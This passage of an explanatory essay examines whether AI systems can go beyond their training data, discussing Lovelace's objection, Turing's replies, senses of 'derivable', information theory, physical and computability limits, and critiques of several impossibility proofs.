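# Are AI systems limited to what can be derived from their training data and initial parameters?

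## The argument and the terms it uses

Most of the AI systems that people have argued about since the early 2020s are artificial neural networks, which are computer programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the program does well on a collection of examples. A common claim is that these systems can produce nothing beyond what went into them, namely the program's design, its starting numbers and the examples. On this view, a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, can rearrange human knowledge quickly and on a large scale but can't add to it. The claim is older than electronic computers. Whether it holds depends largely on what exactly goes into such a system.

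### How a neural network is made and used

A network's *architecture* is the fixed plan of its arithmetic. In each layer, the program multiplies the input numbers by other numbers, called *parameters*, and adds up the products. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the process with its own parameters. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to one layer. The architecture determines which numbers are multiplied together, but not the values of the parameters, and large models have billions of them.

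The *initial parameters* are the values before training, which developers usually draw at random. The *training data* are the examples, which for a language model are text cut into short pieces called tokens. Researchers usually treat the examples as draws from the *training distribution*, a probability distribution over all possible examples.

Training also needs a *loss*, a number that measures how poorly the network's outputs match the training data. A language model outputs a probability for every token that might come next, and its loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25, 0.69 for 0.5, and 0 for 1. The training program lowers the loss by *gradient descent*. For each parameter, it calculates how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, then moves the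 parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this for many batches of examples. The final values are the *trained parameters*.

A toy network whose output is its input times a single parameter, w, illustrates all of this. Its training set has one pair, input 2 and correct output 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the error is 4, and the squared-error loss is 16. The gradient there is −16, so a step size of 0.1 moves w up to 2.6. The next step moves it to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Given the input 10, the trained network outputs 30, though neither number was in the data. If the architecture had been "input plus b" instead, the same pair would have driven b to 4, and the output for 10 would have been 14. Both rules fit the one example perfectly. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one of the many rules that fit its data equally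 well, and here the architecture supplies it.

Language models go through more training after the first round. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that led to ChatGPT, as three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on answers that people wrote. Next they train a separate reward model to predict which of several texts people would rank highest. Finally they fine-tune the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly. These steps change parameters, so they count as training, and the human answers and rankings count as data. After training ends, the parameters don't change.

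To use the model, someone supplies a *prompt*. The program runs the prompt through the frozen parameters and gets a probability for each possible next token. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because sampling is random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

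Two functions summarise the whole process:

θ = A(θ₀, D, s)

y = g(θ, p, r)

Here A is the training procedure, architecture included. It takes the initial parameters θ₀, the data D and a random seed s (a number that fixes the chance choices made during training, such as the order of the examples), and it returns the trained parameters θ. The program that runs the finished network is g. It takes θ, a prompt p and the random bits r that sampling uses up, and it returns the output y. Fix everything on the right-hand sides and y has only one possible value. (On real hardware, rounding can differ slightly between two otherwise identical runs. Those differences can go under s and r.)

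### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The claim about AI goes back to a remark about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Punched cards were to control it. Babbage lectured on the engine in Turin in 1840, and Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French in October 1842. Ada Lovelace's translation, with extensive notes she added, appeared in October 1843, which is why later writers sometimes cite 1842 and sometimes 1843. In the last note, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She added that it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate new truths.

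Lovelace thought the engine could produce numbers that nobody already had, but that a person had to supply the method. Elsewhere in her notes, she wrote that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, so long as people knew the series of operations to go through. She also imagined inventing laws for series arbitrarily and having the engine deduce results that no one would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she expected little practical use from this.

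More than a century later, Turing (1950) listed nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, including Lovelace's. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had read her remark as a description of the machines built or planned at the time and had left open whether a machine could in principle "think for itself". Turing added that the Analytical Engine was a universal digital computer, so with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, it could imitate any digital machine that could originate something.

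In the better-known part of his reply, Turing addressed a variant of the objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He answered that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he was hasty in working out what to expect of them. He suspected that this variant rested on a fallacy, the assumption that a mind presented with a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. Since no mind does, working out consequences from data and general principles can be valuable even to the person who supplied both. Another variant is that a machine never does anything really new. Turing responded by asking who could be certain that his own original work had not simply grown from a seed planted in him by teaching.

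Turing gave a different answer at the end of the paper. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its initial state, its education and its other experience, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child and teaching it, rather than writing one that simulates an adult. The teacher would be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside such a machine, and the idea that it does only what people know how to order it to do would then seem strange. Turing also thought it wise to include a random element, which helps when a learner has to search among many satisfactory solutions. He also considered how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules already describe how it will react to any history. His answer was that those rules never change, and that learning alters more modest, temporary ones. In the notation above, A and g stay fixed while θ changes. In a BBC lecture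 on 15 May 1951, he quoted Lovelace again and compared the programming of the future to teaching, as The Aperiodical's *I’ve re-recorded Alan Turing’s “Can Computers Think?” radio broadcasts* (2018) recounts.

The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix argues in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality* (2021) that surprise does not meet Lovelace's objection. She says Turing replaced Lovelace's question with a different one, since many things, such as rainbows, surprise people without originating anything. In her view, originating something takes "creative autonomy", the ability to interpret a set of expectations and make something of one's own out of them. A pupil who has mastered long division has only "operational" autonomy. Delacroix finds Turing's answer about learning more promising, but holds that learning machines, whether those Turing described or today's, have at most operational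 autonomy.

### The modern argument in five steps

Recent versions of the claim name training data as the limit, rather than the orders that Lovelace named. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) puts this most plainly, arguing that current models learn from human data and so "they cannot generate knowledge outside of that data". The paper grants that a model can know more than any single person and can reach new ideas by extrapolation, and it denies only "discovery from first principles". *From Generative AI to Innovative AI* (2025) argues that generative systems interpolate between existing patterns and recombine them, so they cannot produce groundbreaking theories or new artistic styles. In March 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, described language models as filling in the blanks between known facts, or "manifold filling", according to Slashdot's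 *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says*. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) extends the claim to agentic systems, which carry out long tasks in many steps, arguing that they still depend on knowledge that people produced.

Others reject it, some flatly. Masley, in *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, defines knowledge as justified true belief and observes that even a web search can give someone a justified true belief that nobody held before. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), on AI in scientific discovery, is more guarded, saying that strong versions of the view that AI merely reproduces existing knowledge have become harder to maintain in their original form. *NOVA* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a system produces genuinely new knowledge or recombines what it "has already seen".

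Much of this disagreement is hard to assess while the claim stays one sentence long. With its steps written out, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI system is a physical computer.
2. Its output is therefore a function of its code, initial parameters and training data.
3. What is a function of these is derivable from them.
4. What is derivable from them contains nothing beyond them.
5. So the system cannot go beyond them.

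Step 1 is a claim about what kind of thing an AI system is, and step 2 is an inference from it about what fixes the system's behaviour. In the notation above, step 2 implies that A, g, θ₀ and D determine y. But the two functions also contain s, r and p, which step 2 leaves out. A defender of the argument could answer that random bits carry no knowledge, and that whatever a prompt adds comes from the user, not the machine.

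Step 3 moves from "function of", which is about what determines what, to "derivable from", which has at least five meanings. The argument is valid only if "derivable from" means the same thing in steps 3 and 4. Mathematics usually comes in at step 4, because information theory has theorems showing that processing data adds no information about their source.

Step 5 is the conclusion, and it is also the only step that people can check by looking at what the systems produce. One clear case of a system going beyond its code, initial parameters and data would show that something earlier in the list is false. It would not show which step. So the theory and the experiments have separate work to do:

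| Step | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Physical computer | What physics and computability theory rule out, for machines and for brains |
| 2. Function of code, initial parameters and data | Where a system gets information beyond its training data |
| 3. Function, so derivable | Five meanings of "derivable from the training data" |
| 4. Derivable, so nothing beyond | The theorems that say processing adds no information; What a learner with limited computing time can gain from computation |
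| 5. Cannot go beyond | How models perform on inputs unlike their training data; Whether outputs can be newer or better than the training examples; Mathematical and scientific results that were in no training set; Whether a model can form a new concept or axiom |

### Fundamental and contingent limits

People who agree that AI systems have a limit may mean different things by it. A limit is *fundamental* if it holds for every possible machine, regardless of its architecture, training, or supply of time, memory and energy. It is *contingent* if a different architecture, a different training method or more of these resources would remove it. Hartree made much the same distinction between what the machines of his day could do and what is possible in principle.

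*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), a preprint, argues for a fundamental limit. Its thesis is that no finite system of formal rules can originate an awareness of its own limits, although it can check and apply a truth about them once somebody supplies it. One might object that a language model can go on learning and so has no fixed rules. According to the preprint, new parameters make a new system, and the theorem applies to that one too. If the proof works, which is a separate question, no amount of retraining would remove the limit.

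Most of the limits that writers attribute to current models are contingent. Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that language models can achieve what the philosopher Margaret Boden called transformational creativity, a change in the current style of thinking. But they attribute this limit to present training methods and expect that other learning architectures could get around it. *Quo Vadis?* points out that today's models generally cannot keep learning after deployment, which also depends on how developers build and run them. Even the sentence from *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* is about "current" models trained on "human data", and the same paper describes learning by self-play, as in chess, where the system generates its own training data. Limits on time and energy are slightly harder to classify. A search that would take a thousand years on today's hardware is out of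 reach for a contingent reason, but no machine could complete one that needs more energy than the universe contains.

The five steps don't depend on any particular architecture, training method or budget, so if they are sound, the limit is fundamental. It may also apply more widely than the people who use the argument intend. Turing's list of what makes an adult mind (initial state, education, other experience) looks a lot like θ₀ and D. If a brain is a physical system whose output is a function of its starting state and its history, steps 3 to 5 apply to people as written. Anyone who argues that the limit applies to machines but not to humans has to find a relevant difference between them.

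## Five meanings of "derivable from the training data"

Step 3 of the argument depends on the word "derivable", and the same answer can be derivable in one of these five senses and not in another:

- An output is a *recombination* of the data if it consists of parts that are present in the data.
- It is *determined by* the inputs if they fix it as a function, whether or not anyone can work it out.
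- A claim is *deducible from* the data if it follows by logic from statements in them, so that it can't be false while they are all true.
- A claim is *statistically supported by* the data if they make it more probable without entailing it.
- An answer is *reachable* if the system can find it with the time, memory and energy available.

The five meanings apply to different kinds of things. Any string of symbols, even nonsense, can be a recombination of the training data or be determined by inputs. Only a statement that is true or false can follow from the data or be supported by them. Reachability depends on the available computing resources, so an answer can become reachable when computers improve.

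### Six test cases

Suppose a system's training data include the rules of arithmetic, the standard axioms of mathematics, the rules of chess (but no games), plenty of English prose and the published results of physics.

Suppose someone asks an AI system for the prime factors of 3233, which are 53 and 61. The number is in the prompt, and the factors are deducible from it and the rules of arithmetic. They are also easy to find. A composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 57, so a program that tries the primes in order finds 53 on its sixteenth division. Examples of other multiplications give only weak statistical support for the answer, since they show that when a product ends in 3, its factors end in 1 and 3 or in 7 and 9.

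The factors of a 600-digit product of two 300-digit primes follow from the number and the rules, as before. But there are more than 10²⁹⁷ primes of up to 300 digits, and a machine that tried 10¹⁸ of them every second for ten billion years would test fewer than 10³⁶. Much faster methods exist, but no published one could factor a well-chosen product of this size on any existing computer. RSA encryption depends on this, since its users publish the product and keep the factors secret. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor such numbers quickly, and a large enough quantum computer could.

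A theorem can follow from known axioms even when nobody has found a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem was an example until it was proved in the 1990s. According to the theorem, xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Computers had already confirmed this for every exponent up to four million, which was some evidence that the theorem was true. A program that listed all possible proofs in order of length and checked each one would eventually have found a proof, but the search might have taken longer than the lifetime of the universe.

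Chess is a finite game, so its rules determine which opening move is best, or which moves tie for best. In principle, one could find out by working backwards from every final position, but nobody has. The answer is among White's 20 legal first moves. The rules don't include statistics on how often each move wins, but a program can generate some by playing against itself.

A new sentence made of words from the training data, such as "The lighthouse keeper audited eleven walruses", is a simple case of recombination. It doesn't follow from anything in the data, and nothing there suggests that it is true.

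The last case is the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Existing theory may entail a prediction, and earlier results may make one probable. Whether the prediction is right depends on the world, so somebody has to run the experiment to find out.

The table assumes that the system prints a correct answer in each case, or simply prints the sentence.

| Output | Recombination | Determined by | Deducible from | Statistically supported by | Reachable |
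|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors of 3233 | Yes, of digits | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Yes |
| Factors of the 600-digit product | Yes, of digits | Yes | Yes | Hardly at all | Not with published methods and existing computers |
| Theorem with no known proof | Yes, of symbols | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, by checked cases | Unknown until someone finds a proof |
| Best opening move in chess | Yes, one of 20 | Yes | Yes | Not by the rules alone | A strong move is; a proof that it is best so far isn't |
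| New sentence of old words | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Result of an experiment not yet run | Yes, of digits | Yes | Only if existing theory entails it | Often | A prediction is; confirmation needs the experiment |

Every entry in the "determined by" column is "yes", and would still be "yes" if the answers were wrong. If the system had given 51 and 63 as the factors of 3233, its inputs would have determined that output too.

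### Where steps 3 and 4 come apart

If "derivable from" means "determined by", step 3 is true almost by definition, provided the inputs include the prompt and the random bits. Step 4 then requires that whatever the inputs determine contains nothing beyond them, which is far from obvious. A 600-digit product of two large primes determines its factors, but a person who has the product doesn't automatically have the factors, and RSA encryption relies on them being hard to find.

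A stronger sense of "derivable" makes step 4 more plausible, but then step 3 fails. The toy network trained on one pair, input 2 and output 6, and gave 30 for the input 10. If the parts are whole numbers, 30 is not a recombination of 2 and 6. It also can't be deduced from the pair, because "input plus 4" fits the pair as well as "input times 3" does, but gives 14 instead of 30.

A full description of the program, its data and its random bits does entail what the program will print, but that is a statement about the program. One could deduce from the description that the program will print "the moon is made of cheese" without learning anything about the moon. Similarly, one could deduce that the system will predict a certain experimental result, but not whether the prediction is true.

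*A Non-Formulable Theorem* also starts from the "determined by" sense, treating a language model at any instant as a system with fixed weights, rules and input. The preprint accepts that such a system can check a proof about its own limits, and might even compose the paper as an exercise in text generation, but not that it could originate the theorem. This is hard to reconcile with the concession about checking. A program that can recognise a valid proof can also generate every string in order of length and check each one, so with unlimited time it would find every valid proof. If such a search doesn't count as originating anything, then the dispute is about the word "originate", and the theorem doesn't limit what the program can output.

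### The claim that AI only remixes

"It only remixes what is already there" is probably the most common form of the argument outside technical papers. Whether it is true depends on the size of the parts. If the parts are letters or words, every book in English is a remix, including those that introduced new ideas in physics. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words, so using only existing words excludes very little. If the parts are whole sentences or paragraphs, remixing would be a serious limit, and researchers can test for it by measuring how much a model copies.

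The recombination claim is worth debating when the parts are ideas and techniques. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), which describes AI agents that design algorithms and write proofs for them, reports "limited originality beyond recombination". The agents were good at surveying the literature and combining earlier ideas, and their best results were sophisticated adaptations of known techniques. When a review exposed a flaw, they often patched it locally instead of changing direction. This is useful evidence that one system had difficulty going beyond recombination, but it can't show that another system, or the same one with a better model, would have the same difficulty.

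*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) goes further and argues that prompting can't reach outside an existing symbolic space because it combines what is already there. Systems that search for solutions and score them have a similar restriction, since the problem statement has already fixed what type of object they search for. The chess case, with its list of 20 moves, fits this account well. But so does the search for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where the language and the axioms fix what counts as a proof, and few people would call that proof a remix. The paper also calls its position "an empirical bet, not a first principle". The position would be refuted if a system proposed a new category of object that later proved valuable.

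In Mind Matters' podcast interview *The Challenge of Definitively Proving Creativity in AI* (2025), George Mappouras, who has proposed a "Turing Test 2.0" for machine intelligence, asks how much a system may know beforehand if its result is to count as new. He objects that the Lovelace Test, under which a computer is creative if its output goes beyond what its programmer intended or can explain, doesn't answer this. His own standard is "new functionality", and he says that what people mistake for it in AI is a combination of what already exists. In one of his examples, an AI could describe where the hands of a clock should go at 6:30 but couldn't draw the picture. He accepts that developers can fix such failures with a better-balanced dataset, so this one, at least, is not inevitable.

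His human examples are harder to separate from recombination. He counts basketball players learning to shoot more from behind the three-point line as new functionality. Those shots miss more often but can still score more on average. A player who makes 35 per cent of them averages 1.05 points per attempt, while one who makes half of his two-point shots averages 1.00. The tactic therefore combines an old skill with the scoring rules and some arithmetic, but it was still a discovery that changed the game. If such combinations count as new functionality for people, they should count for machines too.

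### How a conclusion can be in its premises and still be news

Step 4 has its best philosophical support when "derivable" means "deducible". D'Agostino (2013), in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, describes what he calls the received view, that deduction never adds information. The logical empiricists, philosophers associated with the Vienna Circle, used this view to explain how mathematics could be certain without resting on experience. Carl Hempel's example was the step from "This figure is a right triangle" to "This figure is a triangle", which repeats part of the premise. Hempel held that every deduction works like this, so that no mathematical result goes "one iota" beyond its assumptions.

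Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap turned the idea into a measure by identifying the information in a sentence with the possible states of the world it excludes. If tomorrow will be either rainy or dry and either windy or calm, there are four possible states. "Rain and wind" excludes three of them. "Rain" excludes only the two dry states, which "rain and wind" already excludes, so deducing "rain" from "rain and wind" adds no information. A valid conclusion never excludes a state that its premises leave open. "Rain or no rain" excludes no state and so carries no information, like every other logical truth. A contradiction excludes all four states and so carries the most information, which Bar-Hillel and Carnap admitted might seem strange at first.

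By this measure, the factors of the 600-digit product are no news to someone who knows the product and the rules of arithmetic, and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem gave mathematicians no information. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called the lack of a better account "a scandal of deduction". He argued for using the concept of information in logic in *Surface Information and Depth Information*, and his answer was to separate two quantities. Depth information depends on all the possibilities excluded by contradicting the premises, however well hidden the contradictions, while surface information depends only on those whose contradictions show up at a given level of analysis. Deduction raises surface information by exposing contradictions, but it can't raise depth information. The main weakness of this answer is its narrow range. D'Agostino notes that Hintikka's case covers the logic of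 "all" and "some" but leaves out the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not".

D'Agostino and Floridi argue in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* that even the simpler logic, also called Boolean logic, can be informative. They point out that the received view clashes with this logic's likely intractability. A truth table, the obvious way to test whether a conclusion follows, needs 2ⁿ rows for n basic sentences, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows for 300 sentences. Probably no method is fast in every case.

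Their reply defines the logical words by the information a reasoner actually has, instead of by truth and falsity. Suppose Ann knows that her key is in the drawer or in her coat, and that it isn't in the drawer. She can conclude that it is in her coat without assuming anything more. Now suppose she knows only that it is in one of the two places, and that in either case Ben must have moved it. To conclude that Ben moved it, she has to assume that the key is in the drawer, see what follows, and then do the same for the coat. D'Agostino calls this assumed information, which she doesn't actually have, "virtual information". Deductions that don't need it are uninformative, and a computer can do them efficiently. Allowing assumptions inside assumptions, to increasing depth, gives a series of more informative systems that get closer and closer to ordinary logic.

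Factoring fits this account. One can write "these two numbers multiply to the given product" as a formula made of "and", "or" and "not", whose unknowns are the binary digits of the factors. The formula for the 600-digit product has about 2,000 unknowns, and a program that works directly on it has to guess their values provisionally.

So "contains nothing beyond them" also has two readings. If it means that a conclusion rules out no further possibilities, step 4 is true of everything that can be deduced. But then a machine could prove every open conjecture that the axioms entail without going "beyond" its data, and a human mathematician working from the same axioms would have the same limit. If it means that nobody learns anything they didn't already know, step 4 is false.

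### A proof that no algorithm can be creative

Mappouras's own test uses the second reading. A system passes if it can extract a functionality it hasn't yet extracted from the information it already has, without receiving anything new. In the interview he said he saw no path to a machine that passes, but he wanted to leave the question open so that nobody could accuse him of ruling out success by definition.

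Two months later, Mappouras and Rossides (2025), in *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, announced a formal proof that there is no such path. They define artificial general intelligence as the ability to be creative and innovate in a field in a way that unlocks "new and previously unknown functional capabilities in that field". Their theorem is that no algorithm can demonstrate a functional capability that was not already in the initial algorithm. They conclude that no AI can be truly creative in science, engineering, art, sport or anything else, though it can combine and permute existing capabilities.

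The proof relies on the NAND gate, a circuit element with two binary inputs that outputs 0 when both are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Combinations of NAND gates are enough for all classical computation, which *Classical and Quantum Causality in Quantum Field Theory* describes as a standard result. A statement that holds for every NAND circuit therefore holds for every algorithm, and Mappouras and Rossides argue by induction on the number of gates. A single gate computes NAND and shows no new capability. They then split a circuit of k gates into one gate and the remaining k − 1. If neither part shows a new capability, the whole circuit is supposed to show none either.

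That last step assumes that a capability missing from both pieces is missing from the whole. XOR, the function that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, is a counterexample. One NAND gate can't compute it, and neither can two or three. Four can:

| x | y | a = x NAND y | b = x NAND a | c = y NAND a | b NAND c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
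| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is XOR. We can split this circuit as the proof does, into the three gates that produce a, b and c and the one gate that combines b with c. None of the first three gates outputs XOR, and the final gate by itself computes only NAND, so XOR appears only when the pieces are connected. If the induction step were valid for capabilities of this kind, it would prove that NAND gates can't compute XOR, which contradicts the standard result that the proof starts from.

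The probable reply is that XOR is only a combination of NANDs, and that the theorem allows for combinations. This defends the theorem but makes it much weaker, because everything that any algorithm does is a combination of NANDs. A program that factored the 600-digit product would be combining existing capabilities, and so would one that designed a working drug or proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century. The theorem then amounts to the claim that algorithms do what circuits of NAND gates can do, which doesn't exclude any particular output.

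It also no longer matches the definition of creativity, which compares a capability with what the field already knows, not with the parts of the algorithm as the proof does. The wiring of the four-gate circuit determines what it computes, so one could say XOR was "already present" in it from the moment it was wired up. But a capability can be present in an algorithm in that sense and still be unknown to everyone in the field until someone runs the program.

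The same answer may also apply to people. If a large enough circuit could reproduce what a brain does, then Newton's theory of gravity was a combination of NANDs too. Mappouras said in the interview that either creativity is algorithmic, in which case machines will eventually have it, or "there's something else" in human beings. The proof gives no reason to prefer the second option, which would need independent evidence that brains do something no circuit can.

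## What physics and computability theory rule out, for machines and for brains

Hardly anyone disputes step 1 of the argument, that an AI system is a physical computer. Physics limits what such a computer can do, and mathematics limits it further. But these limits would support the conclusion only if they depended on what was in the training data. They also wouldn't distinguish machines from people unless brains were exempt from them.

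### Energy, memory and speed

In 1961 Rolf Landauer calculated that a computer must use at least k_B T ln 2 of energy to erase one bit, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the laws of physics never merge two different states of a closed system into one, so the information in an erased bit must go either into another part of the memory or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Flipping a bit requires no minimum energy because a second flip undoes it, so no information is lost. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any calculation using only steps that it can undo, which means Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits and not to computing itself.

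In 1981, Jacob Bekenstein found that an object's size and energy limit how much information it can hold. If it held more, lowering it into a black hole could break the second law of thermodynamics.

Lloyd's speed limit comes from quantum mechanics. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from its previous one, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Spreading the energy over more processors doesn't help, because each one then runs more slowly. Lloyd applied the formula to an imaginary one-kilogram laptop that converts all its mass into usable energy.

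| Limit | What it caps | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Energy needed to erase one bit | at least k_B T ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |
| Bekenstein | Bits inside a sphere of radius R with total energy E | at most 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) | 2.6 × 10⁴² bits for one kilogram within 10 centimetres |
| Lloyd | Operations per second with energy E | at most 2E / πħ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ per second for one kilogram |

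No real computer comes near these figures. Lloyd estimated that a kilogram of matter in a litre could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits, far fewer than Bekenstein's formula allows, and that the laptop would then be a plasma at about a billion degrees. Ordinary matter that stored one bit per atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts the laptop's maximum speed a thousand times lower than Lloyd did for parallel computing and a billion times lower for serial computing.

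A very large training run in the mid-2020s takes roughly 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If each of them takes 1,000 logical operations and erases 1,000 bits, Lloyd's laptop would finish the run in about 10⁻²¹ seconds. Landauer's minimum energy for the run would be about 400 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in two weeks. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, a tiny fraction of what physics allows.

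Brains have the same limits. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* treats every physical system as registering and processing information, with the same cap on its speed. A brain that runs on about 20 watts at body temperature can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

The formulas for these physical limits include energy, temperature and size, but not training data. The limits cap how much a machine can compute and store, whether or not its results were in the data. For example, a program that copies a theorem from its data could use as much energy and as many operations as one that proves a new theorem.

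Physical limits do rule out some methods. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Lloyd's maximum speed for ten billion years, would complete about 10⁹³ operations, far too few to factor the 600-digit product by trying primes one at a time. This excludes only that method, for people as well as machines.

### Problems that no program can solve

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape, following a finite table of rules. He meant it as a model of a person calculating by rote. The *Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything a definite procedure can. It can't be formally proved, because "definite procedure" is an informal idea, but nobody has found a counterexample.

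In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger, physical version: a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. An ordinary computer can't simulate quantum systems in this strict sense, so he had to invent the universal quantum computer. Landgrebe and Smith point out in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that this version is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem.

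There are problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best known is the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. A program that always got this right could, for example, settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. One can write a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. The conjecture is true if that program runs forever and false if it stops.

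Turing proved that no such program exists. Suppose H is a program that takes any program and any input, and always determines correctly whether the program stops on that input. Then one could write another program, D, that takes a program P as its input and uses H to check whether P stops when given its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if H outputs that D stops, and stops if H outputs that D runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so H can't exist.

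No program can be H, so no training data could produce it. The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer in all of infinitely many cases, and this limit also applies to a person who follows a definite method. But it doesn't put any particular yes-or-no question out of reach. For any finite list of programs, some program gives the right answer for every item, since it could store the answers in a table.

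Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931. A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules with a mechanical test for whether something is a proof. Gödel showed how to write, in the language of arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "this system has no proof of G". Because proofs can be checked mechanically, a system that proved G could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, which is what G states, so G is true. This is the core of his first incompleteness theorem. His second theorem is that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

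*A Non-Formulable Theorem*, a preprint, argues that a finite system can't originate an awareness of its own limits. The argument builds on Gödel's result, which is sound, but fails because it adds two mistakes. It assumes that a program can always decide whether a statement is derivable by listing all the derivations. If a derivation exists, the program will eventually find it, but if none exists, the search never ends. The preprint also argues that manipulating symbols can't produce a statement about the system's own incompleteness. But the usual proof of Gödel's second theorem depends on the system deriving just such a statement, "if this system is consistent, it has no proof of G".

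### Problems that cost too much

A machine may be able to solve a problem in principle and still never finish. Suppose the fastest way to solve a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, so adding one to n doubles the work. The Earth-sized computer, with its 10⁹³ operations, could handle n up to about 309. A computer a thousand times heavier could reach only about 319.

Mathematicians have proved that, for chess extended to boards of any size, the time any method needs to find the best move grows exponentially with the size of the board. For many other problems, including checking whether a deduction in Boolean logic is valid, exponential growth is widely believed but unproven. Both the proof and the conjecture concern the hardest cases, so a particular case may be easy.

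These limits restrict what is reachable, but they are little evidence that people have an advantage over machines, since nobody has shown that people can solve the hard cases either. Several writers have still tried to prove that one of the mathematical limits makes machines less capable than people.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

In 1959, the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that human minds aren't equivalent to machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in his books. Suppose a formal system S captures everything that a certain mathematician could ever prove. If S is consistent, it can't prove its Gödel sentence G. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so S doesn't capture everything she can prove. The same reasoning applies to any S, so Lucas concluded that no machine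 is equivalent to her.

The argument is weakest where it claims that she can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if* S is consistent, and S can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that S is consistent. If S were complicated enough to match a human mind, she would have no way of knowing this. Experts have wrongly thought that far simpler systems were consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a set of axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

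Gödel's theorem also applies only to consistent systems, and neither mathematicians nor language models are consistent in all their statements. A language model can output G along with the statement that G is true.

Turing had already replied to this kind of argument in 1950. He accepted that any particular machine has limits, but noted that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has none. He added that outdoing one machine on one question isn't the same as outdoing all machines at once. Another well-known reply uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so, but nobody would conclude that Lucas is less intelligent.

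### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved that nobody can feasibly build a system with human-like cognition by learning from data. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the proof and explains what is wrong with it.

The proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can sample situations paired with how people behave in them. She has to find a program, no longer than a set length, that picks a suitable behaviour slightly more often than guessing would. The target is deliberately low because, if reaching it takes an impossible amount of computation, so does building anything better.

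Van Rooij and colleagues start from another problem that computer scientists consider intractable. Someone can draw strings of bits, each string labelled 0 or 1, and knows that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which. A learning method that could always do Dr. Ingenia's job would solve this problem, since one could train the method on the labelled strings and see whether it beat chance. So if the problem is intractable, no such learning method is practical.

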